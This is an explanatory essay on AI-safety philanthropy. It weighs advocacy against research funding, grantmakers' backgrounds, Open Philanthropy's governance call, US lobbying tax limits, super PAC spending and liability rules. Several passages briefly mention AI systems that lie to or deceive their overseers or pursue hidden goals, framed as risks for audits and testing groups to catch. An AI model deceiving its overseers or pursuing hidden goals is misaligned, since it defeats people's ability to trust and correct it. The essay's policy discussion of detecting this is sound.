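A campaigner who built up the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US advocacy group, made this argument in seven online essays in 2025. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that a few researchers can make many advocates more effective, but that no research finding can replace political pressure. He called most of the field's good ideas "orphaned" because nobody was drafting them in language that legislators could approve.

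The ratio alone cannot show that he is right. Suppose that progress on policy grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers and, separately, with the logarithm of the number of advocates. Then:

value of an extra advocate ÷ value of an extra researcher = (importance of advocacy ÷ importance of research) × (researchers ÷ advocates)

With three researchers per advocate, an extra advocate is worth three times as much as an extra researcher if the two kinds of work are equally important. If research is three times as important, they are worth the same.

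The campaigner blamed the imbalance partly on who makes the grants. He counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams. He argued that the academic-style thinkers may find research easier to appreciate and may be friendly with the researchers who apply.

For his last essay, he also checked whether AI safety grantmakers had experience outside effective altruism. He read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmakers at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One person had spent a decade in charge of fundraising at mainstream charities, and five others had worked at such charities in other roles. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation.

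He called this a quick census, and it has weaknesses. Public profiles leave things out, and one person decided who counted as an academic-style thinker. Someone who wrote policy papers and then advised a senator could be counted in either group. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, changing panels of evaluators recommend the grants, so a staff list is a poor guide to who decides. He also had an interest in the result, since CAIP had depended on donors in this field. He did send the essay to the five funders a week before publication, and said their corrections left his main point intact.

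Even an accurate census would not show whether a funder favours research because it has hired researchers, or hired them because it had already decided that research mattered most.

As a remedy, he wanted AI safety funders to set out their goals and weights in a written scoring system, and to explain in writing whenever they overrode the score. He had spent five years helping about 30 US counties score applications for homelessness funding in this way. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised and three for enrolling clients in health insurance. He said he had never learned how many meetings with officials or edits to bills Open Philanthropy would expect from CAIP for $2 million.

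Written weights would make a preference for research easier to spot, but they would be less help in identifying good advocacy. A housing charity can report results every year, while an AI bill may take many years to pass and might have passed without the advocacy. Scoring groups on their meetings will also lead them to hold more, whether or not the meetings influence policy.

### How much money research can absorb

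A 2026 essay, written for a contest about how to run the OpenAI Foundation, puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at $180 billion and notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, so the essayist thinks research cannot use billions of dollars soon. Film-makers, advertisers and election campaigns already know how to spend on that scale; Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion.

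Recent grants count against part of this. Coefficient Giving, which is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, has encouraged grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for the best staff. The essayist also proposes paying senior researchers $500,000 to $1 million a year to leave AI companies for safety work. A thousand of them at the top rate would cost $1 billion a year, so how much a donor can spend on research depends on how much the donor is willing to pay each researcher. But higher pay would buy little extra research if it mostly went to people already doing the work.

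Political spending has the same weakness. Television companies will happily take another $100 million for advertisements, but that money may change very few votes.

The essayist also claims that technical safety advances remain optional unless the law requires companies to use them. One example is a US military targeting system that, according to the essay, killed 120 children in Minab, Iran, while working exactly as designed. Better alignment would not have helped, and neither would a safeguard meant to stop customers from disobeying the developer. But AI companies have adopted some safety measures voluntarily, such as restricting dangerous models and pausing training. The argument is strongest for safety measures that cost a lot and do little for the product, and for whichever company is least willing to adopt them.

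### What the governance call would pay for

By late 2024 Open Philanthropy had opened its own call for AI governance proposals. It named two ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, deliberate misuse and loss of control over autonomous systems, and did not rank them. It invited work in six subject areas:

| Subject area | Examples of eligible work |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Security standards for trained models; ways to monitor computing power |
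| Policy development | Government proposals detailed enough to debate and carry out |
| Frontier company policy | Incident reports, outside audits and limits that trigger stronger safeguards |
| International AI governance | Ways for major states to cooperate |
| Law | Liability, antitrust and sound legal drafting |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | Forecasts and studies of how a catastrophe might happen |

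The call covered part of what the campaigner said was missing, since it would pay people to work out policies in detail and help get the drafting right. None of its six areas was lobbying or winning public support. Established groups could apply for general support and set their own priorities, but Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for these grants and discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. First grants would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

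The call also supports part of the campaigner's complaint about procedure. Open Philanthropy published its main criteria, including the applicant's track record and whether the project could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk. But it weighed them "holistically", without assigning points, and did not plan to give feedback on most initial applications.

By the time the call closed in January 2026, the funder had become Coefficient Giving. It said it wanted its staff to spend more time looking for critical gaps themselves. It has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

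Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, described some of those gaps in an October 2026 podcast interview, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He wants organisations that can independently test the most capable models, investigate accidents, check companies' safety claims and hold the companies to account. He also wants more specialised groups, with different groups testing whether AI systems lie or pursue hidden goals, tracking whether people can still understand the systems' reasoning, and probing how easily AI could help with a biological attack.

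Most items on this list would help against both misuse and misalignment, though hidden goals and unreadable reasoning are mainly misalignment problems and help with biological attacks is mainly a misuse problem. Muehlhauser thinks many of these projects could attract substantial donations but lack people willing to build them. The campaigner blames the grantmakers instead. Both could be right, because talented advocates may never apply to funders they expect to prefer research.

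Some policies also lack the technology to carry them out, which counts against the view that the field already has enough ideas. If the United States and China agreed to pause the training of new models, each would need to check that the other's data centres were only running existing models. Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds prototype tools for this, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on the problem. He said that if the two countries reached a deal within a month, they would have to shut the data centres down completely. A donor who paid for more lobbyists and no engineers might win an agreement that the countries could not realistically keep.

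### Legal limits and donors' preferences

Whoever their grantmakers are, US foundations have a tax reason to prefer research over advocacy. A private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying must pay a penalty tax. A public charity can lobby within limits. For instance, one that spends $2 million a year and chooses the test based on spending can put at most $250,000 into lobbying. Balanced policy research does not count towards that limit. Neither kind of organisation can support candidates. Donors can fund unlimited lobbying through other kinds of nonprofit, but they cannot deduct those gifts.

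British charities also face limits on policy work. When 80,000 Hours advertised for its first senior in-house lawyer, it said some of its most ambitious plans depended on legal questions, such as how much policy work a UK charity can do.

Donors also have political preferences. In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's governance team and a critic argued online about how much it mattered that Good Ventures would not fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The staff member said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. Other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and years of searching had yielded only a few projects good enough to recommend.

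The critic thought that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that this would discourage people from founding groups to work with the political right. The staff member denied the figure, particularly for the governance team, and the critic conceded that the share might be much lower there. Neither gave a full breakdown by donor, so outsiders cannot tell how much right-of-centre work went unfunded because of Good Ventures' preferences.

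The results of the November 2026 elections make the question more pressing. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation, vetoed it, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republicans in the House.

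The clearest gap in advocacy for a national law may therefore be a shortage of groups that Republicans trust. Such groups would have supporters to work with. Wiblin notes that Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have led efforts to act on AI, and that almost 80 per cent of Republicans nationwide want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

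### Political money and its risks

The AI industry still appears to spend far more on politics than safety groups do, though its advantage has shrunk. The contest essayist puts the industry's federal lobbying in 2025 at $105 million, against $310,000 for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. These figures exaggerate the difference because they compare one safety group with a whole industry, which also lobbies on matters such as chip exports.

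Figures for election spending are newer and come largely from official filings. Super PACs are US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it directly to candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, give these amounts as of mid-October:

| Group | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against most AI regulation | $28.4 million spent; more than $20 million left |
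| Tomorrow Together | For AI safety | $4 million in announced spending |
| Public First | For AI safety, with money from Anthropic | $3 million in its latest gift to a group backing Scott Wiener, a California legislator |
| Guardrails Alliance | For AI safety | $1.2 million spent against candidates whom Leading the Future supports |

The three safety groups' amounts total $8.2 million, less than a third of what Leading the Future had spent. That total excludes earlier gifts by Public First, so the true gap is smaller. Hashim and Irwin think the safety side is now willing to outspend Leading the Future, which reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Anthropic's role makes it hard to divide the money neatly between industry and its critics.

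Leading the Future's record shows that heavy political spending does not guarantee the AI policy that donors want. The group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

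Safety donors could make a similar mistake. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to offer a lot of political money to a handful of advocacy groups in Washington, most of which think alike about tactics. He argues that if the money is spent too narrowly and visibly, it will unite opponents and raise suspicion. Heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to stop talking about AI. He wants donors to build a wider range of groups first. On this view, advocacy needs money for new organisations much more than larger budgets for existing ones, so "policy is neglected" is too vague to guide a grant.

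Donors can also become political targets. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". If a foundation funds both alignment research and lobbying, a political fight over the lobbying could make it harder for its researchers to work with the government.

Successful advocacy might also reduce the money available for further advocacy. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, have much of their wealth tied to AI. The OpenAI Foundation certainly does. A law that slowed the leading AI companies could lower the value of their shares and reduce how much these donors can give. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might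 not matter much, since safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress slowed.

### What governments have done

The complaint that nobody was drafting AI bills was out of date by late 2026. Two members of the House had drafted the Great American AI Act, which runs to nearly 300 pages. Leicht describes it as a national version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, with stronger enforcement and more money for the government centre that tests models. In exchange, it would override many other state AI laws, as the industry has long wanted.

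AI companies also draft bills. Anthropic had been showing members of Congress one of its own, which leaked in the autumn. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #191*, calls it a weaker bill similar to the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's bill would make dangerous training harder to stop. If so, independent drafting can be valuable even when many people are writing bills, for the same reason that independent tests are valuable when companies already test their own models.

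Existing rules and current proposals cover both misuse and misalignment. A rough sorting looks like this:

| Rule or proposal | Status | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies publish how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | California law | Misuse |
| Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Both |
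| Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary White House accord, September 2026 | Both |
| Companies secure trained models against theft | Proposal with support in both parties | Misuse |
| Switches to shut down dangerous systems | Proposal with some support in both parties | Misalignment |
| A ban on models that can do too much without written reasoning | Wiblin's suggestion | Misalignment |
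| Protection for staff who report dangers | Proposal with some support in both parties | Both |

Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, counts the California law as one of the safety movement's real wins. But the law mainly requires companies to report, and a company can fully describe inadequate precautions. The White House accord covers stronger measures, but nobody can enforce it in court. Some federal work is under way despite the president's opposition to binding rules. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October, commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and asked an official to set up an incident-reporting system.

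Public money is scarcer than this activity suggests. The US centre that tests advanced models has about $15 million a year. Britain spends roughly 50 times as much on equivalent work, relative to its economy. A small advocacy grant could therefore have a large effect. If a $2 million campaign had a one-in-ten chance of doubling the centre's budget for four years, it would add an average of $6 million in public spending, three times its cost. It would add much less if Congress was likely to raise the budget anyway.

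Good proposals can fail for reasons that more advocates would not fix. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay by critics who think warnings of human extinction from AI are sincere but wrong, agrees that societies spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. It gives pandemics as an example. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. The critics attribute this to voters rewarding politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparation. They also object to treating problems such as AI-assisted biological attacks as something for alignment to solve.

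### Rules that change both kinds of incentive

Many policies are hard to classify as either misuse or alignment work because they change companies' incentives for safety in general. An outside auditor can check both how a developer blocks dangerous requests and whether its models deceive their overseers. A liability rule makes a company pay for more of the damage its AI causes, whether a criminal misused the AI or the AI acted on its own.

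As a hypothetical example, suppose that a company is considering two safety measures. Each would cost $10 million and prevent $40 million in expected damage. Because misuse brings bad publicity and lost customers, the company would bear 30 per cent of that damage, but it would bear only 10 per cent of the damage from misalignment:

| Safety measure | Saving to the company now | Saving if it is liable for half the damage |
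|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | $12 million | $20 million |
| Preventing misalignment | $4 million | $20 million |

The company pays for only the first measure without the liability rule, as the industry-coverage argument predicts, but pays for both once the rule applies. A donor who accepts that argument could therefore reduce misalignment by funding work on liability, without funding any alignment research. If the company had been ignoring both dangers, the same rule would have improved its conduct on both.

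Liability works less well for disasters that would bankrupt the company. For those, requiring an audit before release may work better, since it applies before anyone has been harmed. But if the law requires auditors to check only for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, a company can comply without testing whether its models pursue hidden goals, and the law will do much more about misuse than about misalignment.
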